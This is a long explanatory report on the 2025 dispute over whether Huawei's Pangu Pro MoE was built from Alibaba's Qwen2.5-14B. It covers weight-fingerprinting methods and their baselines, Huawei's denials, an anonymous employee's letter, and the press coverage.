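# How the claim that Huawei's Pangu copied Alibaba's Qwen was received, and what followed

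## The allegation and Huawei's answers, July 2025

Pangu is a family of AI models that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, has developed since 2021. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built one of them, Pangu Pro MoE, out of Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from the Chinese internet company Alibaba. Huawei denied the allegation, which rests mainly on a statistical comparison of the numbers inside the two models. Huawei's answers depend on the difference between reusing another developer's code and reusing its trained model.

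### Pangu, Ascend and the release of 30 June

The Pangu series covers language, computer vision and scientific computing, as Zhang Xinyue (2025) wrote in TMTPost's *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's Qwen*. Its users are mostly institutions. Reuters reported in *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* that they are in government, finance and manufacturing, and that observers had come to see Huawei as lagging behind its rivals despite its early start. Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI research lab, developed Pangu Pro MoE.

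On 30 June 2025 Huawei announced the open release of a 7-billion-parameter Pangu model, the 72-billion-parameter Pangu Pro MoE, and software for running models on its own chips. According to The Decoder's *Huawei is open sourcing AI models from its Pangu series*, the larger model's weights were available immediately on GitCode, a Chinese developer platform, and the smaller model was to follow. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model or examine the numbers. Qwen2.5-14B's weights are also open, so outsiders could compare it with Pangu Pro MoE without help from either company.

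Much of what was at stake for Huawei was the reputation of its AI chips, called Ascend. US export restrictions limit China's access to Nvidia's AI chips, and The Decoder, in *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, described Huawei's chips as a way around those limits. A good model trained on Ascend shows potential customers that the chips can do the work. *Pangu Pro MoE* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), Huawei's technical report on the model, describes training on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with about 4,000 Ascend processors. It concludes that the chips can produce a leading model among those with fewer than 100 billion parameters. If the model had started from Qwen's weights, part of its learning would have taken place at Alibaba, and it would be weaker evidence of what Ascend can do.

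### Mixture of experts and upcycling

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which relates a token to the other tokens in the text, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. In an ordinary, or "dense", model, every token passes through all of the weights. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore have many weights but use only some of them for each token.

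Pangu Pro MoE has 48 layers and 64 such experts, in eight groups. The router picks one expert from each group, and four further experts process every token. Each token therefore uses about 16.5 billion of the 72 billion parameters. The grouping is Huawei's own variation on the design. Each group typically sits on a separate device, so that no device stands idle while a busier one finishes. Tang and colleagues wrote that they chose the model's dimensions, including the number of layers, by simulating candidate designs on two Ascend products.

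Converting a trained dense model into an MoE model takes less compute than training an MoE model from scratch. *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this. The developer copies the dense model's feed-forward block once for each expert, adds a new router, keeps the remaining weights, and trains the result further. In the paper's experiments, the converted models clearly outperformed the original dense models after extra training that used about half as much compute as the original training.

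A drawback of upcycling is that the new model remains tied to some of the old one's design choices, as Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *OLMoE*. They also listed Alibaba's Qwen2 among upcycled models, so the technique itself is respectable. HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had upcycled another company's model and presented the result as a model it had trained itself.

### The order of events

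- 30 June: Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE.
- 2 July: Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), writing as HonestAGI, submitted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* to a preprint server.
- 4 July: HonestAGI published the work on the code-sharing site GitHub.
- 5 July: Noah's Ark Lab issued its denial.
- 7 July: TMTPost reported that the GitHub repository was no longer up.

Press accounts generally begin with the GitHub post and leave out the preprint from two days earlier. Their dates also differ. Reuters dated the post to 4 July and Huawei's denial to Saturday 5 July. VOI's *Huawei Denies Model AI Pangu Plagiarizing Alibaba's Qwen* puts both events a day later, with the denial on Sunday 6 July. The other dated reports support 5 July for the denial.

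### How HonestAGI compared the models

The paper lists six authors' names and only one institution, the "Honest AGI Community". Reuters could not contact the group or learn who was behind it. Zhang Xinyue reported that the author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

Yoon and colleagues proposed a fingerprint, a statistical pattern in a model's weights that might show whether it was derived from another model. They looked for it in the attention weights because upcycling can change the feed-forward weights directly, and a developer can easily alter smaller components such as biases.

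1. In every layer, take the four attention matrices, known as query (Q), key (K), value (V) and output (O). The first two determine how much each token draws on the others, the third what it takes from them, and the fourth passes the result on.
2. For each matrix, calculate the standard deviation of all its entries, a single number for how widely they spread around their average.
3. Put these numbers in order from the first layer to the last. A model with 48 layers gives four sequences of 48 numbers.
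4. Normalise each sequence by subtracting its mean and dividing by its own standard deviation.
5. Calculate the Pearson correlation between each sequence and the matching sequence from the other model. A value of 1 means that the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its sequence to the longer length by linear interpolation first.

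Based on the dimensions in Huawei's technical report, one Q matrix in Pangu Pro MoE holds about 26 million numbers, which step 2 replaces with a single number. Step 4 puts the curves of different models on a common scale for plotting, but it does not affect the correlation, since Pearson's coefficient already ignores differences of scale and offset. The method therefore compares the shape of each model's profile across its layers and does not check whether individual weights agree.

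For Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O. The press widely reported their average, 0.927.

How unusual 0.927 is depends on the scores of other pairs of models. Across twelve models, Yoon and colleagues found that most correlations fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Within the Qwen family, they ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Pangu's average is above both ranges, though its Q value of 0.867 is within the Qwen range. The twelve-model figures include both related and unrelated pairs, so a stricter comparison would use the range of scores between models known to have no common origin.

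The group then tried the method on models whose origins are public. Nvidia made Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct by fine-tuning a Meta model, and the two have nearly identical attention curves. Two community models derived from Qwen2.5-7B also kept its profile. Yoon and colleagues again reported strong similarity between Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and the dense Qwen-1.8B, from which it was upcycled. That upcycling is documented, and the case is the closest of these to the Pangu allegation. These results support the claim that a fingerprint can survive fine-tuning and upcycling, but they give no error rate for unrelated models. Commenters on Chinese forums soon argued that standard deviations are too weak a basis for an accusation of copying.

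Yoon and colleagues also compared feed-forward weights. Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B look much alike in all three types of feed-forward matrix, whereas two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2-57B-A14B, differ substantially in all three. Yoon and colleagues called this compelling evidence of upcycling. It extends the resemblance beyond attention, but their measure of normal variation here was a single pair of models. They also had to account for the different vocabularies Pangu and Qwen use to divide text into tokens, and guessed that Huawei had given random starting values to the tokens that did not match.

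The group gave two different figures for Pangu's training, 13 trillion tokens in its account of the experiments and 15 trillion in its conclusion. Huawei's own documents differ in the same way. The technical report gives 13 trillion, while Ascend Tribe's model card *盘古 Pro MoE*, which accompanied the weights on GitCode, gives 15 trillion. For the allegation to be true on either figure, the inherited profile must have survived much more additional training than the fine-tuned models in the group's checks had gone through.

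The strength of the accusation also varies within the paper. Yoon and colleagues wrote in the abstract that the Huawei model "is derived from" Qwen, but in the introduction that it "may have been derived" from it. They also raised copyright violation and fabrication in the technical report, and conjectured that pressure to show off Ascend chips was a motive.

### The copyright notice and the missing repository

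HonestAGI's GitHub post also pointed to the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's released code, as Zhang Xinyue reported. This is much easier to check than a correlation. Such a notice shows that a file includes code from the Qwen project, but not where the model's weights came from.

The repository then vanished. The Decoder reported that the analysis had been deleted but was still readable on the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. The GitHub user sweetsky123 posted a copy in *LLM-Fingerprint*, remarking that the earlier repository had "inexplicably disappeared". Neither source said who removed it.

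The copy includes later additions to the analysis. At the suggestion of other developers, HonestAGI had compared the bias terms that the models add to their queries, keys and values, along with the weights of the normalisation step before attention, and again found closely matching curves. The group stressed that such biases were a hallmark of Qwen models up to version 2.5, and that most other open models no longer have them. A developer who adopts Qwen's code could keep the bias terms and still train their values independently, so matching values across the layers would be harder to explain by code reuse alone. The group also reported, from early results, a resemblance in the models' activations, the signals that pass between layers as a model reads text.

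### The statement of 5 July

Noah's Ark Lab replied in a post on the Chinese messaging platform WeChat, according to ICT Business' *Huawei Dismissed Accusations of Copying Rival AI Models*. The lab described Pangu Pro MoE as a basic large model that it had developed and trained on the Ascend platform, according to BiaNews' *Suspected of "plagiarizing" Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, Huawei Pangu team responds officially* (2025). Reuters quoted the denial that followed, that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". Incremental training means taking another developer's finished model and training it further. Upcycling followed by more training fits that description, so the statement, read naturally, denies the main charge, although the word "upcycling" does not appear in the quoted passages.

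The lab also said that the model's architecture had key innovations, including the grouped experts, and that Pangu Pro MoE was the first large model of its kind built entirely on Ascend.

Zhang Yushuo (2025), in Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, quoted the lab as conceding that some foundational components included "portions of open-source code from other open-source LLMs". The lab added that it had followed the licences and marked the copyright notices in the source files, and that this was common practice. The Chinese wording, which the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reprinted in *华为人才离职创业公司估值1亿美元* (2026), refers only to the code implementation (代码实现) of some basic components. This reuse accounts for the Alibaba notice. Reuters noted that the lab had not specified which open-source models it had drawn on.

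The passages that these outlets reproduced contain no reply to the correlation figures. They also don't contain the phrase "from scratch", which TMTPost and The Decoder used when paraphrasing the lab's position. This small difference affects how one reads a second answer from inside the company.

### Wang Yunhe's internal reply

Wang Yunhe, who became director of Noah's Ark Lab in March 2025 and left Huawei a year later, answered the allegations on the company's internal network during the controversy. Yicai's *Huawei Ex-Staff Draw Capital as AI Agent Startup Secures Angel Funding* (Li, 2026) reported that Wang said Pangu was not developed entirely from scratch, but that all the open-source components came from public communities, in compliance with the rules, and infringed nobody's rights. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 gave the same account on the same day in *华为多名AI人才离职创业* (2026).

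Both reports date from June 2026, eleven months after the event. Neither quotes Wang directly, and their wording is similar enough that they may share a source. In both accounts, Wang refers to the Pangu model in general and does not name Pangu Pro MoE.

The reply may be consistent with a claim of training "from scratch", even though it sounds like a retreat. A language model's code and weights are separate. The code specifies how many layers there are, how attention works and how the router selects experts. The weights are the values that training produces when a computer runs that code over trillions of tokens. A team can take Alibaba's published code, keep the copyright notice, start from random weights and train its own model. It could then truthfully say both that it had not started entirely from scratch and that it had not trained another company's model further.

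The two answers would conflict only if Wang's "components" (组件) included trained weights. The paraphrases of Wang's answer leave that possibility open, but the lab's public statement limited its admission to code.

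## The argument over whether the similarity proved copying

Pangu Pro MoE's resemblance to Qwen2.5-14B could come from shared code or inherited weights. Some commenters on Chinese forums questioned HonestAGI's average correlation of 0.927, arguing that a standard deviation contains too little information to establish that one model was derived from the other.

### Why a high correlation can mislead

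Shuffling the numbers in one of Pangu's query matrices would ruin that part of the model but leave their standard deviation unchanged.

Comparing how the values change from layer to layer restores some information, but less than a score of 0.927 suggests. Suppose one model has four layers with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an unrelated model has 2, 3, 5 and 6. Subtracting each model's mean leaves (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5) and (−2, −1, 1, 2). The products of the matching numbers add up to 7. Dividing this by √(5 × 10), where 5 and 10 are the two sums of squares, gives a correlation of 0.99, even though the models have nothing in common except that their values rise with depth.

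Real curves with 48 points are more complicated, so they are less likely to agree closely by accident. But models of similar design may follow similar trends without any copying. An ordinary significance test doesn't settle the dispute, because it only measures whether two curves are related, not why. The useful comparison is with the scores of pairs of unrelated models, called the unrelated-pair baseline.

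HonestAGI accepted part of the objection. On the GitHub page that sweetsky123 copied, the group conceded that one or two kinds of overlap could be coincidence, and that some other models in its comparison also overlapped in their V and O matrices, the two on which Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B score highest. But it argued that Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also matched in too many other places to be coincidence.

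Additional matches strengthen the case much only if they are independent of one another, because a common design that makes one curve similar may do the same to others. HonestAGI's activation test has this weakness. The group ran 1,000 batches of text from the Pile, a public text collection, through the models and compared the size of the activations at each layer. The group itself noted that these sizes commonly grow with depth in models of this type, much like the values in the four-layer example.

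### The search for a baseline

The paper's twelve-model comparison only partly answers the objection. Of the fourteen models that Yoon and colleagues listed for their experiments, nine are Qwen models, three are Llama models (one derived from another), and the other two are OLMoE and Pangu. Apart from Pangu, the unrelated pairs therefore come from only three families. A score of 0.927 looks unusual among these models, but the comparison is a poor guide to how often unrelated models score that high.

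A year later, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) published a fuller baseline in *Who Built This Model?* They ran a version of HonestAGI's score on 27 pairs of models from different developers, 10 pairs of different sizes from the same series, and 20 pairs in which one model is a further-trained version of the other. They also ran their own score, Trace.

| Relationship | Pairs | Standard-deviation score | Trace |
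|---|---|---|---|
| Different developers | 27 | 0.48 to 0.96 | 0.03 to 0.62 |
| Same series, different size | 10 | 0.57 to 0.99 | 0.45 to 0.93 |
| Further-trained version | 20 | 0.997 to 1.000 | 0.997 to 1.000 |

Five of the 27 unrelated pairs scored above Pangu's 0.927 on the standard-deviation measure, including Qwen2.5-7B with Mistral-7B at 0.931, and more than half scored above 0.7. Pangu also scored lower than every further-trained version, although trillions of tokens of extra training could plausibly reduce its score. On these figures, 0.927 is compatible with either account of Pangu's origin.

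The Trace column complicates this reading. To calculate Trace, Chen and colleagues square every entry in a matrix, add up the squares, take the square root, and correlate the results across layers. Entries in a language model's weight matrices usually average close to zero. When they do, the result is the standard deviation times a constant, which does not affect a correlation. The Trace and standard-deviation scores should therefore be almost identical for the same matrices. Yet Mistral-7B and a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek score 0.93 on one and 0.17 on the other.

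Trace also covers the three types of feed-forward matrix, but their correlations would have to average about −0.84 to explain that gap. If they do, unrelated models can have sharply different feed-forward curves, and HonestAGI's finding that Pangu's feed-forward curves resemble Qwen's deserves more weight than its attention scores. Otherwise, Chen and colleagues' version of the HonestAGI score must differ from the original, and the five high-scoring pairs are a weaker guide to what 0.927 means. Their list of models does not include Pangu, so the table doesn't show which explanation is right.

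### What newer methods compare

Several later methods keep more information than a standard deviation does. Some use a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. Reordering the rows or columns does not change these values, so a developer cannot hide a model's origin that way.

In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure how each matrix's strength is distributed among directions by fitting a power law to its largest eigenvalues, which are the squares of its singular values. They then compare how two models' layers rank by the power law's exponent, which, unlike the standard deviation, doesn't change when a matrix is rescaled. They find that feed-forward layers separate independently trained models more clearly than attention layers do, which is another reason to take HonestAGI's feed-forward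 comparison seriously. However, HonestAGI showed the feed-forward resemblance only as curves and gave no correlation that others could compare with a baseline.

Trace reduces the singular values to a single total, but Chen and colleagues added a second measure that compares the directions. This measure can distinguish a model from a further-trained version of it. Qwen2.5-14B and its instruction-tuned version score 1.000 on the standard-deviation measure but 0.632 on the direction measure.

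In *AWM*, Zeng and colleagues (2026) match up the parts of two models' weight matrices before measuring their similarity. They reported perfect classification on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. In Chen and colleagues' own test of the method, all 27 unrelated pairs scored below 0.01 and all the further-trained versions scored at least 0.997. The method was much less useful for recognising models from the same series.

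### The lesson drawn in modelDNA

In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) write that people argued for days over the Pangu similarity score of 0.927 until it appeared beside the scores of unrelated pairs. For this reason, their tool, which compares a model with 37 known base models, shows the range of unrelated scores from its own database next to every result. The strongest conclusion it gives is that a model's weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" another's.

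The tool combines four kinds of evidence, including the standard-deviation curves and singular values, into an estimated probability. It reports a match only at 0.90 or above and labels anything from 0.50 up to 0.90 suggestive but not conclusive. If it cannot calculate one kind of evidence, it uses the average from unrelated pairs instead, so that missing data does not count for or against copying. Bin Adil and Aamir chose these rules because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed case. On models with documented parentage, the tool found the right parent for all 13 derived models and matched none of the 107 unrelated pairs.

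The paper cited HonestAGI's score for Pangu but reported no test of its own. Its account of the dispute is unreliable in two places. It treated 0.3 to 0.7 as the usual range of scores for unrelated pairs of models, although HonestAGI's range includes related pairs. It also stated that no neutral party had been able to rerun the numbers, but Pangu's weights were public, and a researcher at Tsinghua University had tested them by a different method in August 2025.

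### A direct test of Pangu and Qwen

Ruichong Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, checked whether the channels of Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B match one by one. Both models represent each token as a list of 5,120 numbers, called an embedding, and each position in the list is a channel. Two models trained separately from random weights would not be expected to develop matching channels. A model that began with another's weights would inherit its channels, perhaps in a different order, since a developer can rearrange them consistently throughout a model without changing its output.

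The test has four steps:

1. Collect the embeddings of all tokens that appear in both vocabularies. Pangu's has 153,376 tokens and Qwen's has 151,665, of which 101,486 are common to both.
2. Find the rotation that brings one model's embeddings as close as possible to the other's. This is a grid of 5,120 by 5,120 numbers.
3. Pair each channel in one model with one in the other so that the rotation's values at the paired positions add up to the largest possible total, c. A perfect match gives 5,120.
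4. Estimate how likely a random rotation would be to reach that total, using p ≈ n! × exp(−c²/2), where n is the number of channels.

The factor n!, the number of possible pairings, corrects for having searched through them for the best one. Zhang required a p-value below 2 × 10⁻²³ for a match. With 5,120 channels, that threshold corresponds to a total of about 280.

For Pangu and Qwen, the total was 3,862, or 75% of the maximum, and the p-value was 10 to the power of −3,222,373. Zhang reported similarly small values for the attention weights and for the experts that process every token. The matrices were close to pure pairings, in which each channel in one model matches a single channel in the other. Zhang concluded that Pangu Pro MoE reuses weights from Qwen2.5-14B and questioned the reliability of Huawei's technical report.

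The p-value is the chance of such a match if the rotation were completely random, which is an idealised picture of two unrelated models. It is not the probability that Huawei's denial is true. Zhang also warned that rounding errors could make the true p-value much larger, and gave the extreme example of an error that halved the total. By the same formula, half the total would still give a p-value of about 10 to the power of −793,000.

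Zhang also compared Qwen2-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, which its developer made by training the earlier model much further. The p-value for that pair implies a match of about 71%, so Pangu's 75% match with Qwen is consistent with a model that started from Qwen's weights and was then trained much further.

Zhang's controls matter more than the size of the p-value. The method found no significant match between Llama-3.1-8B and either of two Qwen models, or between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. By contrast, an older method that compares activations gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B similarity scores above 0.8 in some early layers, which is a further reason to give little weight to HonestAGI's activation results.

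To check whether similar training data could produce a match, Zhang trained four small models, using two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. Models with the same starting weights matched even after training on different data, but sharing only the data did not produce a match. If the result holds for larger models, similar training data would not explain the match between Pangu and Qwen.

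Reusing Qwen's code would not normally produce the similarity either, because code does not determine which channel takes on which role. It could do so if both companies had started from identical random weights, but that is unlikely for two separate projects. The method also cannot show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. Zhang relied on the release dates to infer who copied whom, since Qwen2.5-14B came out about nine months before Pangu Pro MoE.

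The technical evidence therefore makes it more likely that Pangu inherited Qwen's weights than that the two models only share code. This conclusion depends mainly on Zhang's analysis, and much less on the 0.927 similarity score that started the argument. Zhang's analysis is the work of one researcher and used only a handful of unrelated models as controls. Huawei has not answered it in its statement of 5 July, which came out a month earlier. Training records or early checkpoints from Huawei would test the claim more directly. Even if Pangu inherited the weights, Huawei could still have trained it afterwards on the 13 trillion tokens described in its technical report.

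## Press coverage, the employee's letter and Alibaba's silence

When journalists covered the dispute in July 2025, a month before Ruichong Zhang's analysis came out, they had HonestAGI's paper, Huawei's code and Huawei's statement. Most relied chiefly on the statement. On 6 July they gained another source, an anonymous letter from someone who claimed to work on Pangu. The writer alleged that a team at Huawei had built models on top of two from Alibaba and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

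### What journalists could check

Chinese business and technology outlets gave the most space to Huawei's response. In Yicai, Zhang Yushuo summarised HonestAGI's claim in one paragraph and used most of the rest to quote Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab. BiaNews also opened with the lab's statement before turning to the paper. In TMTPost, Zhang Xinyue covered more of the evidence, including the Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code and the doubts raised about the fingerprint on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. A reporter could confirm the notice by opening a file, but checking the fingerprint correlation meant downloading a model of about 144 gigabytes, at the usual two bytes per parameter, and writing some code. Neither Yicai nor TMTPost described doing so.

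Reuters asked Alibaba for comment and tried to contact HonestAGI, but heard from neither. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei’s AI Lab Fends Off Accusations It Copied Rival Models* (2025) drew on the WeChat post by Huawei's lab and called the rebuttal an "unusual step" for a secretive laboratory. The Decoder used Huawei's statement and the archived copy of HonestAGI's analysis, and reported the similarity without assessing HonestAGI's method.

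The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, asked Huawei and the letter's author about the letter. According to Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower*, Huawei declined to comment and the author did not answer the newspaper's questions. Alibaba owns the Post, which is a reason to read its coverage with some care, but this does not show that Alibaba had any part in the newspaper's inquiries.

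Some outlets went further than the evidence allowed. dev.ua's *AI conflict in China. Huawei accused of stealing Alibaba's model* described a scandal "between two tech giants" and a "standoff", although Alibaba had accused nobody. The Ukrainian site, which drew on Interesting Engineering and Computerworld, also cited unnamed analysts who thought that buyers in Southeast Asia and the Middle East might reconsider their partnerships, but it gave no example of a buyer who had. It also reported that critics had found references to non-existent studies in HonestAGI's paper, and that nobody had independently verified the letter. Invented references are a reason to distrust the group's scholarship, but they don't affect the models' weights, which anyone can measure.

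The headline of Amanda Liang's article in the Taiwanese newspaper DIGITIMES, *Whistleblower exposes Huawei's PanGu AI model copycat scandal*, presented the copying as fact. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese news, called the letter's author a former employee, but the author claimed to still work at Huawei and to be about to resign. In June 2026, DIGITIMES's *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit* misdated the whole controversy to 2024.

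In June 2024, a year before the Pangu dispute, two Stanford undergraduates apologised for failing to credit the Chinese researchers whose work they had used in an AI model. Times Higher Education reported in *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) that Chinese state-run outlets used the incident to denigrate American research culture. The Pangu allegation could not be used that way, since both companies were Chinese, and Huawei, unlike the students, denied it. Yicai framed it as a question about the integrity of China's own model development.

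Zhang Xinyue listed the Stanford case as a precedent, but dated it to 2025 and attributed the copied model to Moonshot AI. Times Higher Education attributes the model to scientists at Tsinghua University.

### The employee's letter

hw-whistleblower (2025), in *盘古之殇* (roughly "The Tragedy of Pangu"), claimed to be a Noah's Ark Lab employee on the Pangu team. The author remains unidentified. Tech Edition's *Huawei defends AI model amid claims of using third-party code* (2025) dated the letter to 7 July, but a user of a Chinese web forum had already reposted it on the afternoon of 6 July.

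To show a connection with the lab, the author described its internal structure, the hotels where staff lived during long work campaigns in Suzhou, and the working Saturdays with afternoon tea. Colleagues could recognise these details, which make it more plausible that the author worked there but don't show whether the author was right about the models. The author acknowledged that part of the account came from colleagues, and the letter includes no internal records. The author feared that Huawei's information security staff would trace any leak.

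The author's team built Pangu's main language models, while a separate small-model laboratory worked on smaller ones. At first the main team trained on the Ascend 910A, which then supported only a 16-bit number format called fp16. Many developers prefer bf16, another 16-bit format, because it covers a much wider range of values, which makes very large or very small numbers less likely to disrupt training. The author recalled that training in fp16 was far less stable than in bf16.

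The team also had a poor tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. It used a separate token for every Chinese character, digit and space, which wasted computing power. The team tried to give two existing models a new vocabulary. This failed on a 71-billion-parameter model. On a 135-billion-parameter model, it worked only after training on at least another trillion tokens, and the model did not improve. An attempt to train a 230-billion-parameter model from scratch also failed. Meanwhile, Alibaba and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, were training on GPUs and getting further ahead.

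At this point, the author alleged, the small-model laboratory began to produce strong results by continuing the training of other companies' models:

- **Qwen 1.5-110B.** The laboratory presented a new 135-billion-parameter model as a conversion of the old Pangu one. Its scores were about ten points higher on average after training on only a few hundred billion tokens. The author alleged that it was really Alibaba's 110-billion-parameter model with extra layers and wider feed-forward blocks. The old Pangu model had 107 layers and the new one 82, many of its weights had almost the same distribution as Qwen's, and the code still used Qwen's class names. Huawei supplied the model to other divisions and to outside customers.
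- **Qwen2.5-14B.** Inside Huawei, the laboratory described Pangu Pro MoE as an expansion of its own 7-billion-parameter model. The author alleged that it had started from Qwen2.5-14B instead, and that after a few days of training it matched a 38-billion-parameter Pangu model in internal tests.
- **DeepSeek-V3.** After DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models around the turn of 2025, Huawei began work on a 718-billion-parameter model of similar dimensions. The author alleged that the laboratory loaded DeepSeek-V3's weights, froze them and trained the rest, using a directory still named after DeepSeek. Another group was trying to train a model of the same size from scratch.

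According to hw-whistleblower's letter, the laboratory kept training Pangu Pro MoE for so long to disguise its origin that the same computing power could have trained a comparable model from scratch. The whistleblower had only heard from colleagues that the laboratory also deliberately used dirty data to remove traces of Qwen. The 13 trillion tokens given in Huawei's technical report are consistent with heavy further training, but also with the honest training of a new model.

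Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B have different vocabularies. If Huawei's engineers had already replaced the vocabulary of a trained model, as the letter's author described, this difference is only weak evidence that they trained Pangu Pro MoE from scratch.

The author did not dismiss all of Pangu as copied, and wrote that the main team had trained a later 135-billion-parameter model, published as Pangu Ultra, from scratch on Huawei's own hardware and software. By the author's account, the team ran many comparison experiments to keep the training stable, and went back to an earlier checkpoint whenever the gradients, the signals that determine how the weights change, behaved abnormally. The author swore that this work was authentic and called it the team's pride.

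That pride helps explain the letter's bitterness. The author wrote that the small-model laboratory took the main team's data and code and received credit for its own models, and that several of the main team's best people left. Former colleagues went to ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Kuaishou. Some staff had wanted to report the first alleged copying internally, but the author had heard that managers stopped them. The author was also asking Huawei to remove their name from some of Pangu's technical reports.

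### How far other evidence supports the letter

The letter makes three allegations about copied models. The one about Pangu Pro MoE has the best outside support, which comes from Ruichong Zhang's test of the published weights. That test does not confirm the letter's account of how or why the laboratory disguised the model.

The letter adds limited support to the case about Qwen2.5-14B, because HonestAGI had named that model two days earlier and anyone writing on 6 July could have repeated the claim. The allegations about Qwen 1.5-110B and DeepSeek-V3 would better test what the author knew, because HonestAGI's accusation concerned neither model, but the press coverage contains no outside evidence for them. The class names and directory names that the author cited were inside Huawei, and dev.ua repeated the Qwen 1.5-110B claim without independently confirming it.

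Someone from the small-model laboratory might also tell the story differently. The letter's author belonged to a rival team, resented the laboratory's success and admitted lacking the technical skill and opportunity for a thorough analysis. But they also conceded that HonestAGI's analysis might not be strong enough, which a writer intent only on damaging Huawei would have had little reason to do.

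The author complained that Huawei's procedures required staff to track model versions and lineage, but that the small-model laboratory never seemed to have to follow them. If so, the records anyone could use to test the claim about Pangu Pro MoE may be incomplete.

### Alibaba's silence and the Qwen licence

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Zhang Xinyue reported on 7 July that the company had yet to comment on HonestAGI's accusation. DIGITIMES's June 2026 account quotes no later response.

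Alibaba's choice of licence makes its silence less surprising. It released Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that allows anyone to use, modify, redistribute and sell the work without permission or payment. A developer who distributes a modified version must include a copy of the licence, keep the relevant copyright notices and mark the files it has changed. The developer does not have to publish its training data or release its own additions under the same licence.

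Huawei could therefore have lawfully built Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen's weights, and even sold it. HonestAGI's charge of copyright violation would then depend on whether Huawei had met the conditions about notices. If the weights came from Alibaba too, users would not have learned that from the Alibaba notice in Huawei's code.

The more serious question would be whether Huawei had described its work honestly. A customer may not mind that a model began at Alibaba, but may mind having bought it because of a false account of what Huawei's engineers and chips could do. The same applies to a government that counts on Huawei for an alternative to Nvidia.

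Alibaba has given no reason for its silence in these reports, so any explanation is an inference. It may have seen little to gain from a dispute over notices when it had already permitted the reuse. Qwen also benefits when other developers adopt it, and the allegation implied that Huawei had found the model good enough to use as its own. Alibaba may also have been unwilling to accuse a powerful company based on an anonymous paper. Each of these reasons would apply whether or not its engineers believed the accusation.

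### Competitive pressure as an explanation

Several commentators attributed the alleged copying to the pressures on Huawei. These explanations hold only if the copying took place, and a plausible motive is not evidence that it did.

Reuters described how China's large technology companies rushed to bring out rival products after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Inside Telecom added that the Chinese market had more than 200 large language models by the end of 2023, and that some firms had since scaled back their model development. Inside Telecom and Tech Edition presented the letter as an account of a company that had used others' models to catch up with DeepSeek.

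The letter's chronology only partly fits this explanation. The author placed the first alleged copying, from Qwen 1.5-110B, before Huawei's response to DeepSeek-V3 and R1. The team's rivals then were Alibaba and Zhipu, and it faced internal deadlines and growing doubts among Huawei's managers. DeepSeek's success may have increased the pressure, and it is directly relevant to the alleged use of DeepSeek-V3, but it cannot explain how the alleged copying began.

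HonestAGI had suggested another possible motive, the need to promote Ascend, without evidence from inside the company. The Decoder reported that Huawei was promoting its forthcoming Ascend 910C as China's leading alternative to Nvidia. The chip analyst Dylan Patel put the 910C less than a year behind Nvidia's H20, compared with two years for the earlier 910B.

The letter supports the part of this explanation about early difficulties with Ascend. It also weakens the idea that Huawei had to copy, because the author insisted that the main team had trained Pangu Ultra from scratch on the same family of chips. The small-model laboratory had once used Nvidia hardware, but the author wrote that it later moved to Ascend. The author did not accuse it of training Pangu Pro MoE on Nvidia chips. If the letter is accurate, Huawei did a great deal of work on Pangu Pro MoE using Ascend chips but misrepresented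 the model's starting point.

In a discussion reproduced by frontpage, readers on the technology forum Hacker News disagreed about what the letter meant for Huawei's Ascend chips. One thought it confirmed that Huawei had eventually made Ascend work for training. Another thought the letter read like propaganda, and pointed out that DeepSeek had reported large performance gains after Huawei helped it adapt its model to Ascend. Adapting a finished model to new chips is a different task from training one, so both accounts can be true.

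Rewards inside Huawei explain more of the letter's details. The person who posted it to Hacker News saw it as the story of an organisation fixated on performance targets, where gaming the review system worked and managers tacitly approved. A team judged on its next benchmark result would gain from starting with a good model, even if disguising that model later took as much computing power as honest training. This would explain the otherwise odd claim about the computing power used for Pangu Pro MoE, and why managers who did not understand the technology accepted a sudden ten-point improvement as an algorithmic advance. But almost all the evidence for this comes from the letter, whose author had lost out under the system it describes.

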